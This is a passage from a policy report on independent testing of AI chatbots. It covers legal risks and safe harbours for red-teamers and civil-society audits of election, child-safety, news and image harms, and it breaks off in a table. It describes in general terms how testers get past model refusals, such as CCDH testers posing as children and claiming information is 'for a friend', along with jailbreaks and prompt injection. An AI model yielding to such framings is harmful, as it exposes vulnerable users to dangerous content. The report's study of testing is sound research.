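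Governments have focused on other kinds of report. The US coordination group described in Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) deals with software vulnerabilities that AI discovers, not flaws in AI models. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes state laws that require developers to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and, from 2027, within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. A jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone would rarely count as such an incident.

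There are no public figures comparable to Chrome's on how many reports of flaws in AI models developers receive, how quickly they respond or what share of the flaws they repair. FLARE-AI's designers have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. Piao and colleagues found that 65 percent of the policies that mention AI promise a response time, but they did not test whether companies meet it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to publish the number of jailbreaks for each model, their severity and the time taken to repair them. They also want the Frontier Model Forum to disclose how much its members use their agreement to share such information. Raw counts could mislead, because a developer that welcomes reports will receive more of them than one that gives no address for sending them.

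## Legal risks for uninvited testers and proposals to protect them

Many people who could report a flaw had to break the developer's rules to find it. Most charities, journalists and academics test AI systems as ordinary customers, under the standard terms of use.

Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a chatbot writes abuse about some religious groups more readily than about others. She opens six accounts under invented names, so the developer won't treat her differently, and tries several jailbreaks from each. When the developer closes two of them, she opens two more. Then she publishes her results with examples.

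| What she does | How the developer could respond |
|---|---|
| Opens six accounts under invented names | Treat this as a breach of its terms of service, the contract every customer accepts |
| Uses jailbreaks to get abusive text | Suspend her accounts for breaking its usage policy |
| Opens new accounts after a suspension | Claim under computer-misuse law that she had no permission to return |
| Gets round a filter or a limit on the number of questions | Claim that she circumvented a technical protection, which US copyright law restricts |
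| Publishes the results | Sue over lost business, damage to its reputation or copied material |

Account suspension is the most likely of these risks. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that researchers doing public-interest work had lost accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often with Midjourney. They withhold most details to protect the people involved, but they do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, who found what he called a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's image generator. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

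A closed account can also end a researcher's other projects. Longpre et al. conclude from informal discussions with colleagues that people choose milder subjects to avoid trouble, or share their findings only with friends. They acknowledge that these discussions left out anyone the risk had deterred altogether. Their examples of AI developers acting against researchers are account suspensions, not lawsuits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, also says that terms of service suppress research. But it quotes *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), a memo by three of the same people (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre), so it adds little independent evidence.

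Some terms specifically target copyright disputes. In December 2023 Midjourney warned users that if their deliberate infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You". Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's right to the model if they used its outputs in intellectual property litigation. After The New York Times made ChatGPT reproduce its articles, OpenAI asked a court in 2024 to dismiss claims by the newspaper, alleging that it had hacked the model.

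### What US computer law covers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Offenders can face prosecution, and a company that suffers losses can sue. For years, some prosecutors and companies argued that anyone who broke a website's terms had exceeded their authorised access. On that view, the researcher could have committed a crime by using invented names.

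The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. His job entitled him to use the database, though not for that purpose. The court held, by six votes to three, that people exceed their access only if they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them. An improper purpose isn't enough.

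While the researcher's accounts work, she has access to the system, and asking a chatbot for abusive text is probably not an offence under this law. Her position is worse after a suspension, because the developer has arguably withdrawn her authorisation. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that a company had acted without authorisation by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. The Supreme Court left open whether a contract can make access unauthorised or only a technical barrier can.

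In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case closer to the researcher's situation, academics wanted to create fake profiles on hiring websites to test them for discrimination, and feared prosecution for breaking the sites' terms. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., concluded that breaking such terms was not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The decision helps people who audit algorithms, but other courts don't have to follow it.

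In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. It defines such research as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to promote security or safety. This definition may not cover testing whether a chatbot insults one religion more than another, because such bias is not obviously a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI but had not received any.

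Another part of the policy gives bias testers more reassurance. Prosecutors are not supposed to bring charges merely because someone broke a website's terms or created fictional accounts on hiring or housing sites. But the policy binds only federal prosecutors, and the department can withdraw it. Developers can still sue for breach of contract, and states can still apply their own computer-crime laws.

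### The copyright ruling on red teaming

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. Security researchers already have one. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to cover research on bias in generative AI, and supporters argued that it should cover "trustworthiness" research more broadly, including tests for sexually explicit or copyright-infringing answers.

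NTIA, which the Copyright Office must consult, supported the request. According to Klyman and colleagues, so did Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer-crime section.

The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024, for reasons set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office as saying that the proposed research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", and that this was no judgement on its merits. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, then head of the office, attributed the researchers' difficulties to companies' control of their platforms rather than to section 1201. She suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed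 to deal with them.

The refusal was partly good news for testers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy explains that, in the office's view, three common techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201:

- using jailbreaks or prompt injection to get past a model's safeguards;
- opening a new account after a ban or suspension;
- getting round limits on how fast a user can send requests.

The centre has an interest in presenting the outcome as a success, because its allies in the Hacking Policy Council had requested the clarification it describes. But it admits that a tester who breaks encryption to study bias probably still violates section 1201, because the existing exemption covers only security research. It also admits that an official opinion that a law does not apply is weaker protection than an exemption, since a court could disagree.

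Even a full exemption would not have kept the researcher's accounts open, so Perlmutter's point about platforms' control is a good argument for promises from developers. Klyman and colleagues had also conceded before the decision that an exemption would not be enough, because researchers could still face claims under the computer-misuse law.

The next rulemaking began in June 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), and petitions for new exemptions were due by 24 August. On 28 October the office sorted the new proposals and one contested renewal into ten classes for public comment. Supporters have until 7 December to submit evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and supporters can reply until 22 March. The office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so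 the protection for security research should continue. The renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary promises, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. Under the legal promise, a company would agree not to sue a good-faith researcher who followed its published disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under the computer-misuse law, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbade the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research had been done in good faith.

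Under the technical promise, a company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, even if the results might damage its interests. It would offer independent review of applications for research access, let researchers appeal against suspensions, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. This promise matters more in practice than the legal one, because a researcher with legal protection but no account can't do any testing.

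In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems the policy covers;
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days;
- avoid disrupting the service, destroying data or harming other users;
- stop if they came across someone else's data, report it at once and delete their copies.

The protection would cover attempts to produce anything the usage policy forbids, including hate speech and misinformation. Most existing promises covered only conventional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Longpre and colleagues surveyed seven companies' policies in early 2024 and found large gaps.

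| Company | Protection for people who test the model | Explained how it enforced its rules | Had an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some safety research | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, at the company's discretion | Yes | No |
| Meta | Privacy and security research, at the company's discretion | No | No |
| Cohere | Allowed stress tests but made no explicit legal promise | No | No |
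| Google | None | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

Anthropic and Meta both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider removing such clauses the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. Otherwise, a company embarrassed by a finding could decide afterwards that the researcher who published it had not acted in good faith.

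A company's promise not to sue does not protect testers from criminal prosecution. In some places it is a crime to make a model produce certain images, whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, legally protect carefully run tests of this kind.

### What companies have adopted since

After reading a draft of the proposal, and before it was published, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published a summary by some of the paper's authors, calls OpenAI and Cohere exceptions but notes that the scope of their protections was unclear. For instance, a journalist or a charity might not count as "academic".

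Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), by several of the same authors, found that no major developer yet offered testers comprehensive protection in February 2025. Klyman and colleagues had reported in 2024 that several companies would not change their policies until the government compelled them.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers of general-purpose AI a voluntary way to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and to versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" over tests or published findings, which covers both the legal and technical protections in the 2024 proposal. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data,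 endanger the public or use their findings to make threats.

Evaluators must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, but the developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days (about six weeks), roughly half the usual 90 days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

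The promise's main weakness is that it protects only evaluators whom the developer has selected under its own published criteria. It would not protect the researcher with six accounts unless she applied and the developer accepted her. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI asks for "robust safe harbor provisions" in later versions, which suggests that it finds the present ones inadequate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) likewise proposes a safe harbour for invited evaluators, written into their agreement with the developer and limited to the agreed work.

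HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text from January 2026, comes closer to protecting uninvited testers. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties bring claims (HackerOne (2026)). The company cannot decide alone what counts as good faith, and it cannot withdraw protection after the research is done. If the company and the researcher disagree, HackerOne expects both to look to common best practice, but it does not say who would settle the dispute.

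The text applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a firm that builds a travel app on someone else's model can't authorise attacks on that model. Adopting the text doesn't add to the systems a programme covers. HackerOne's explanation also doesn't mention account suspensions, which the technical half of the 2024 proposal addresses.

Companies must opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour for each programme, whereas its older safe harbour for security research applies to new programmes by default. Programmes that adopt the AI safe harbour display a badge, so researchers can check before they start testing. HackerOne's launch statement does not name any adopters. It lists Anthropic as a customer, but customers have not necessarily adopted the safe harbour. HackerOne sells AI testing, so it benefits when more companies invite testers.

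Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it in early 2026, still protected only people who tested systems "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and it asked them to coordinate with the company before publishing. OpenAI was selecting and commissioning researchers for its own red-teaming network. Neither arrangement, nor Anthropic's later programme for cyber jailbreaks, covers someone who wants to measure bias without asking first.

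### Could bad actors claim the same protection?

Someone who wants help with fraud or a weapon could claim to be a researcher when caught. If developers had to accept this excuse, a safe harbour would weaken one of their main defences against misuse.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did. A person would lose it if a later investigation found that they had broken the law, ignored the disclosure rules or harmed someone. This answers the objection to the legal promise well, because developers rarely need lawsuits to stop misuse, and a fraudster who falsely claims to be a researcher can still be prosecuted.

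It works less well for suspensions, which a developer uses to stop harm while it is happening. If an account stays open during an investigation, its owner may get the instructions for a weapon before anyone reaches a decision. To deal with this, Longpre and colleagues sketch a system of registration and appeals:

1. Before starting, researchers submit a form with their names, institution, account key, timetable and the sensitive topics they plan to test.
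2. If the developer's systems flag an account, staff look for a matching form. Without one, they can suspend the account.
3. If there is a form, staff check that the institution is a recognised one, that the violations fit the plan, and that the researcher has followed the disclosure rules.
4. If staff still have concerns, they can suspend the account and contact the institution with their reasons.
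5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision within about 30 days.

Universities or non-profits could also approve researchers and take responsibility if those researchers misuse their access. Longpre and colleagues cite a precedent at Meta, which gave researchers access to social-media data through the University of Michigan.

Such a system would keep out most impostors but also many good testers. Southen, an independent artist, and the Melbourne lawyer who did best on Gray Swan's platform might both have lacked a recognised institution to vouch for them. Registration would also spoil any test in which the tester has to look like an ordinary customer. A trusted intermediary could avoid this by keeping the registration forms and checking them only when the developer flags an account.

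Klyman and colleagues go further, claiming that safety testing adds no safety risks because hostile governments will find the flaws anyway. The accidents in the cyber tests of 2026 show that this claim is too strong, though asking a public chatbot for insults creates no comparable danger. A developer could reasonably protect most text-only tests automatically and require registration for work on weapons or hacking.

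### Lawsuits and visa bans

Civil-society groups that study social media have already faced more serious pressure than suspended accounts. In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a charity that had reported a rise in hate speech on the platform and has since tested chatbots. X claimed that CCDH had broken the platform's terms by collecting posts automatically, and the computer-misuse law by using another organisation's login to a service that analyses posts. X said CCDH's reports had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising.

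Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". X wanted compensation for the effects of the reports but had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. The computer-misuse claim failed because X had not shown the kind of technological harm the law covers. X appealed.

The ruling should help researchers whose published results drive away a developer's customers, at least in California, which has a law against suits meant to silence public debate. But in Texas, X sued Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, after one of its researchers used an account that followed extremists and large brands and found the brands' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. X says this manipulated the result. The judge let the case proceed in August 2024. By then Media Matters had laid off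 staff and partly blamed its legal battles, so even a weak claim can be expensive for a small organisation to fight.

Governments can also put pressure on researchers. On 23 December 2025 the US State Department announced visa restrictions on five Europeans, accusing them of trying to make American platforms censor opinions. The five were Imran Ahmed, chief executive of CCDH; the head of the Global Disinformation Index; the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse; and Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped create the Digital Services Act.

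Ahmed, a British citizen with permanent residence in the United States, sued the next day. On 25 December a federal judge in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining or deporting him. The order did not help the other four. The restrictions were about social media rather than AI tests, but they might make a foreign researcher who needs a US visa hesitate to criticise an American chatbot, and a developer's safe harbour cannot protect against such restrictions.

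### A legal right to data in the EU

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers two kinds of access that don't depend on a company's goodwill. It applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large.

Vetted researchers can request non-public data, such as records of how a recommendation system ranks posts. They must be affiliated with a university or another organisation whose main purpose is research. They must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, or how well a platform deals with those risks. A national regulator, often Ireland's because many large platforms have their European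 headquarters there, decides whether the applicant qualifies. If a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, the platform can ask for changes. Detailed rules for these requests took effect only in October 2025.

A wider group can access public data, such as posts and view counts. Researchers at non-profits can qualify without belonging to a research organisation, though they must still meet most of the other conditions. A freelance journalist seeking non-public data would probably not qualify for either route.

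The Commission has begun to enforce the duty to give researchers access to public data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers. It objected partly to X's terms, which forbade eligible researchers to collect public data automatically. X had relied on terms of this kind when it sued CCDH in California.

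Article 40 covers chatbots only in part. Grok's public replies on X are data on a designated platform. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into how X had introduced Grok's functions. A separate chatbot is covered only if it counts as a platform or search engine and the Commission designates it. OpenAI reported an average of about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation, but user numbers alone do not bring a service under Article 40.

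Designation would not fully solve the tester's problem either. Most conversations with a chatbot are private, so the right to public data would reveal little about them. A vetted researcher could ask for conversation logs, subject to privacy law, and might learn from them how often a failure occurs in real use. But access to logs doesn't include permission to open accounts under false names or try jailbreaks, and a researcher may need these methods to find failures that no ordinary user has triggered yet.

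## Testing by civil-society organisations and the public

Most charities and journalists see only a product's outputs, so what they can prove depends mostly on how they collect those outputs. Five methods are common.

| Method | What testers do | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted questions | Put a fixed list of questions to one or more models and mark the answers | How often those questions get a bad answer, and from which model | Real users may ask something else |
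| Test accounts | Pose as a particular kind of user, such as a child | How a product treats that kind of user | An invented user may not behave like a real one |
| Donated conversations | Collect chats that real users agree to share | What happens in real use, including long conversations | Donors differ from other users |
| Samples of published outputs | Collect images or posts that a system has already put online | How common a harm is among public outputs | Private outputs stay hidden |
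| Public red-teaming events | Invite many people to attack a model for a few hours or days | That particular failures are possible | Little idea of how often they happen in ordinary use |

Scripted questions are cheap and allow a fair comparison because every model gets the same wording, but marking the answers is hard. For ISD's election test in June, de la Fuente and colleagues first used official sources to write a full answer to every ordinary voter question, including deadlines, exceptions and coming changes in the law. An AI model then looked for possible errors, and seven analysts assigned the marks. They called an answer incomplete if its core was correct but a voter who relied on it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. In English, 29 percent of answers fell short, and more than half of those were incomplete. Outdated and inaccurate answers, which most people would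 call wrong, made up 12 percent of all English answers.

To see how a product treats a particular kind of person, testers give an account an age, a location or a history, because questions sent from a blank account can't show this. Doing so usually breaks the developer's terms and exposes the testers to legal risk.

Donated conversations show what people really say to a chatbot, sometimes over months. WildChat, a public collection from 2024, holds about a million conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. People who know that researchers will read their chats probably leave out the most private things. Studying rare topics also requires very large collections. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 percent of US conversations on its consumer site,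 Claude.ai, during one week before the election. At that rate, a researcher would need about a million donated conversations to find 100 such requests.

The timing of tests also matters. About 0.5 percent of US conversations in that sample were about elections and voting, but Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the share on Election Day at more than 5 percent. Only the developer holds all the conversations, so only it can produce such figures, and outsiders cannot check them.

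### Seven AI services and the voting rules

The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned one of the bigger scripted tests before the midterms. The firm Dewey Digital took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked them about every candidate in 63 close races for the House, the Senate and governorships. The questions covered the candidates' backgrounds and policies, likely winners, controversies and voting rules. The non-profit's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports 151,872 answers by late October from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search.

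In a sample from October, 13.9 percent of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9 percent could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all topics, 5.1 percent of answers contained a clear factual error, so the chatbots seem to have been less accurate on voting rules than on most of the other subjects.

Error rates varied widely between services. A third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If the seven services contributed equally to the sample, the overall average implies a rate of about 7 percent across the other four. *Innovating for the Public Good* concludes that the choice of service matters more than the choice of question.

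Autocomplete suggestions have the advantage that the testers did not invent them. But they reflect what people type into a search box, and people tend to write to a chatbot in fuller sentences with details about themselves, which could make the answers better or worse.

The sponsors also had interests that might have affected the choice of questions. The test included attacks on Democratic candidates in ten races, so it can't show whether chatbots handle attacks on Republicans differently. Dewey Digital recorded which sources the chatbots cited, which is useful to anyone who wants to influence their answers, and its head, Tim Chambers, spoke of preparing for "AI strategies for today and to come". These interests matter much less for the voting-logistics results, because anyone can check a registration deadline.

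### The dispute over the developer interface

NPR reported in November that Anthropic objected to the test. Some of the questions had gone to Claude through the developer interface, where the company said some of its safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit replied that it had obtained comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

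Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes two measures that apply on Claude.ai. Every conversation includes standing instructions about political neutrality, and people who ask about registration, polling places or election dates see a banner that directs them to TurboVote, a non-partisan information service. A tester on the developer interface gets neither, and has to switch on the web search that Claude needs to learn about recent changes in the rules.

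However, the banner doesn't correct a wrong deadline. Its link to TurboVote only gives the voter a better chance of finding the right one. The neutrality instructions have little to do with deadlines. The missing safeguards therefore affect how many voters an error would mislead more than how many errors Claude makes, except perhaps where web search was off.

Testers could find out whether the developer interface and the website versions have different error rates by asking both the same questions on the same day, and they could publish the results side by side. If the error rate were one in three through the developer interface and one in four on the website, they would need about 460 answers from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

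ISD's test ranked the two companies' models in the same order. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 89 percent of the English answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as accurate and complete, against 64 percent from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. But they also tested both models through developer interfaces, so the agreement may partly reflect a shared weakness in the method and doesn't resolve the dispute.

In one of Anthropic's own tests, two Claude models responded appropriately to 99.8 and 100 percent of 600 election prompts, which meant refusing harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and helping with legitimate ones. In another, the models searched the web for 92 and 95 percent of questions about the midterms, but a model can search the web and still give the wrong date. Models could achieve both results and still have a high error rate on voting rules, which is a good reason to have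 outsiders choose some of the questions.

A similar dispute arose in 2024, when Meta told the Associated Press that the results of the Columbia University test were "meaningless" because they did not reflect what people would experience with its chatbot. A developer can raise this objection whenever the tested version differs from the consumer product, and only the developer knows exactly how they differ. It could remove the problem by offering testers an automated interface with the same settings as the consumer product. Results from the ordinary developer interface would still be useful, since many people use these models through other companies' apps, where the developer's banner does not appear.

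### Tests for other harms, and what followed

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the charity that X sued, tested how ChatGPT responds to children. For *Fake Friend* (2025), its testers posed as three 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. When ChatGPT refused, they could often get an answer by saying the information was for a friend or a presentation. CCDH also sent 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's developer interface and classified 53 percent of the 1,200 answers as harmful.

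The 53 percent figure has the same weakness as the election results, and it matters more here because a model on the developer interface has no account holder whose age it could consider. The conversations from the test accounts are better evidence about children, but they involved only three characters.

OpenAI said it was working on how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations, and it introduced parental controls in September 2025. By then the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had sued the company, and their lawsuit probably had more influence than the study. Also in September, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit the chatbots' effects on children.

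Researchers had an unusually good record of Grok's sexualised images because Grok posted its pictures publicly on X. At the end of December 2025, large numbers of users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected about 20,000 of Grok's images from the week after Christmas. Of these, 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing, and about 2 percent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

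From a random sample of 20,000 of about 4.6 million images, CCDH estimated that Grok had produced around three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 of children. The figure for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it several thousand too high or too low, and age is hard to judge from a picture. Still, scripted questions could not have revealed the scale of the problem.

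On 9 January 2026, X began letting only paying customers generate images through Grok's public replies, and a few days later it said that it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, two weeks before the European Commission opened its own. AI Forensics had published by then, but CCDH's estimate came out on 22 January, after X had made its changes. Complaints from victims and governments were also a large part of the pressure on X.

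The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, organised a test of AI assistants' answers about news with the BBC. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common, at 31 percent, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers.

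Journalists are well placed to notice when a chatbot misreports their own organisation's work, though their employers also compete with chatbots for an audience. The EBU asked regulators in the EU and its member states to enforce existing laws. The share of answers to the BBC with significant problems had already fallen from 51 to 37 percent since a smaller BBC test earlier in 2025. The developers might have acted on that test or just released better models.

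Evidence of discrimination requires a comparison, as in audit studies of landlords and employers. In July 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology gave five models 77 prompts about voting with a disability. CDT (2024) reports that 61 percent of the answers were inadequate in some way and that more than a third contained incorrect information. The models served disabled voters poorly, but a tester would need matching questions from voters without disabilities to show that disabled voters fare worse than others.

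Some tests compare AI services' answers in two languages. Innovating for the Public Good had four questions translated into Spanish for Arizona, Nevada and Texas. The services refused, failed or gave no answer to 32 percent of the Spanish voting questions, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. When the Spanish answers cited an official source, only 15 percent of the links led to a page in Spanish. In ISD's test, the share of accurate and complete answers was 7 percentage points lower in Spanish for GPT-5.5, but more than 20 points lower for the models from Meta, DeepSeek and Google. Because the gap varies this much between models, it is partly within the developers' control.

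Global Witness, a campaign group, placed job adverts on Facebook in 2023 and let Facebook's algorithm select which adults saw them. The algorithm showed jobs for mechanics mostly to men and jobs for preschool teachers mostly to women. After a complaint, the Netherlands' human rights institute ruled in February 2025 that this was discrimination, and France's equality body reached a similar conclusion later that year. Meta rejected the French decision.

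The best-known study of this type is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament. The error rate was as high as 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but never above 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. In a repeat test published in 2019, all three companies had greatly reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. Amazon's software, which the original study had not covered, got about 31 percent of darker-skinned women wrong. The difference suggests that naming a company helps to get its product fixed, at least where the fault is easy to measure.

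### Public red-teaming events

The first large public testing event took place at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, with support from the White House. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people each had 50 minutes at a laptop to try to make eight language models fail. They could choose from 21 challenges, such as extracting a hidden credit card number or getting a model to make a false claim, and one student persuaded a model that 9 plus 10 is 21.

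Judges accepted about 2,700 successful attacks from more than 17,000 conversations, or 15.5 percent. Participants were all trying to make the models fail and could pick the challenge that looked easiest, so this rate doesn't estimate how often the models fail. Still, people without special access could break every kind of safeguard tested fairly quickly, and the transcripts gave researchers a large collection of attacks to study.

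By the time the organisers published their report in spring 2024, most of the developers had released newer models. No public list shows which attacks led to repairs. Sven Cattell, who founded the group that hosts AI events at DEF CON, has since argued that public red teaming can't work properly until developers describe more fully what their models are supposed to do. The 2024 OLMo trial was an attempt to fix this by stating the model's purpose.

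Later in 2024, the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology and the non-profit Humane Intelligence invited a few dozen researchers to attack several AI systems at a conference in Virginia. In two days they found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. Wired reported in August 2025 that the institute had written up the results but never published them, so other developers and testers could not learn from them.

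Events of this size can also use participants' professional knowledge. The Associated Press reported that participants at the Columbia event rated five models' answers to questions such as where to find the nearest polling place, and judged about half of the answers inaccurate. A crowd of hackers might have missed some of the faults. For example, Proof News reported that Claude called allegations of fraud in Georgia in 2020 "a complex political issue" without saying that several official reviews had upheld the result.

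Critics complain that these events produce more publicity than repairs, which seems largely true of the early ones. A company that provides a model for a weekend gets credit for openness without promising to fix anything. Organisers could ask for more in return, such as a named contact, a date for a public reply to each confirmed flaw, and a second round on the repaired model. Bounty contests like Gray Swan's at least give the sponsor a reason to want usable reports, because it has paid for them. But public events also train people who have never tested a model before, a benefit that counting repairs would not measure.

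### Chosen questions and changing models

The choice of questions strongly affects the result. De la Fuente and colleagues chose ten states with recent changes in the law, lawsuits or past controversies, where models were most likely to be out of date, and they warn that their error rate does not describe the whole country. By contrast, Washington Post reporters asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county and checked more than 3,000 of the results (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office.

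Test results depend on how answers are marked as well as on the questions. In May 2026 Forum AI, which has experts judge chatbots' answers, published a test of four chatbots with more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90 percent of the answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", but slightly under 36 percent contained a factual error. The experts therefore found no factual error in most of the failing answers, but objected to their balance or sources. One of those experts writes in the newsletter Anchor Change that voters go to AI tools to check facts and "the tools are getting it wrong nearly every time", which fits the overall failure rate but not the rate of factual errors.

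A large test can still provide little evidence for any one claim. ISD collected 2,400 answers, but it asked each model only 15 ordinary questions in English for each state, and asked each question once. That is enough to compare models across ten states, but hardly enough to show that a particular model is worse in Ohio than in Utah.

A result can also go out of date before anyone acts on it, as ISD's June figures could have done by November. *How AIs responded to the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (Zhao, 2025) describes a study that addressed this problem by repeatedly questioning 12 models. Researchers asked more than 12,000 questions, collected over 16 million responses, and found that the models' behaviour shifted noticeably with updates and campaign events.

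Researchers at MIT ran a similar service in 2026, the LLM Election Observatory, a public dashboard that tracks chatbots' answers about the midterms in real time (Abazorius, 2026, *Q&A*). Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, want this kind of monitoring to continue so that the public and policymakers have a say in how AI affects politics. Continuous testing can show whether a complaint led to a fix. For example, the States United Democracy Center found in 2026 that ChatGPT and Google's AI had improved but still directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

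Regular testing needs funding every month, including the months without an election. Charities rely mostly on grants for particular projects, and a grant for a report ends when the report is finished. A dramatic number also helps a charity win its next grant and supports its campaign for new laws. Readers therefore have reason to look at the questions and the marking scheme before the headline, and to prefer tests whose full data are available. ISD offers its answers and marks to other researchers on request, so a sceptical developer or a rival group can check them.

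### Who is able to test

Testers outside rich countries are much shorter of money, but more funding alone would not make them independent. Adan and colleagues studied twelve AI evaluation projects concerned with Africa, from late 2022 to 2025. For each, they asked who designed the evaluation and who controlled the computers, data, funding and model access it relied on. Four of the projects show the range of answers.

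| Project | Who designed it | Who controlled the resources | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| International safety test in ten languages | Institutions outside Africa | Institutions outside Africa | None |
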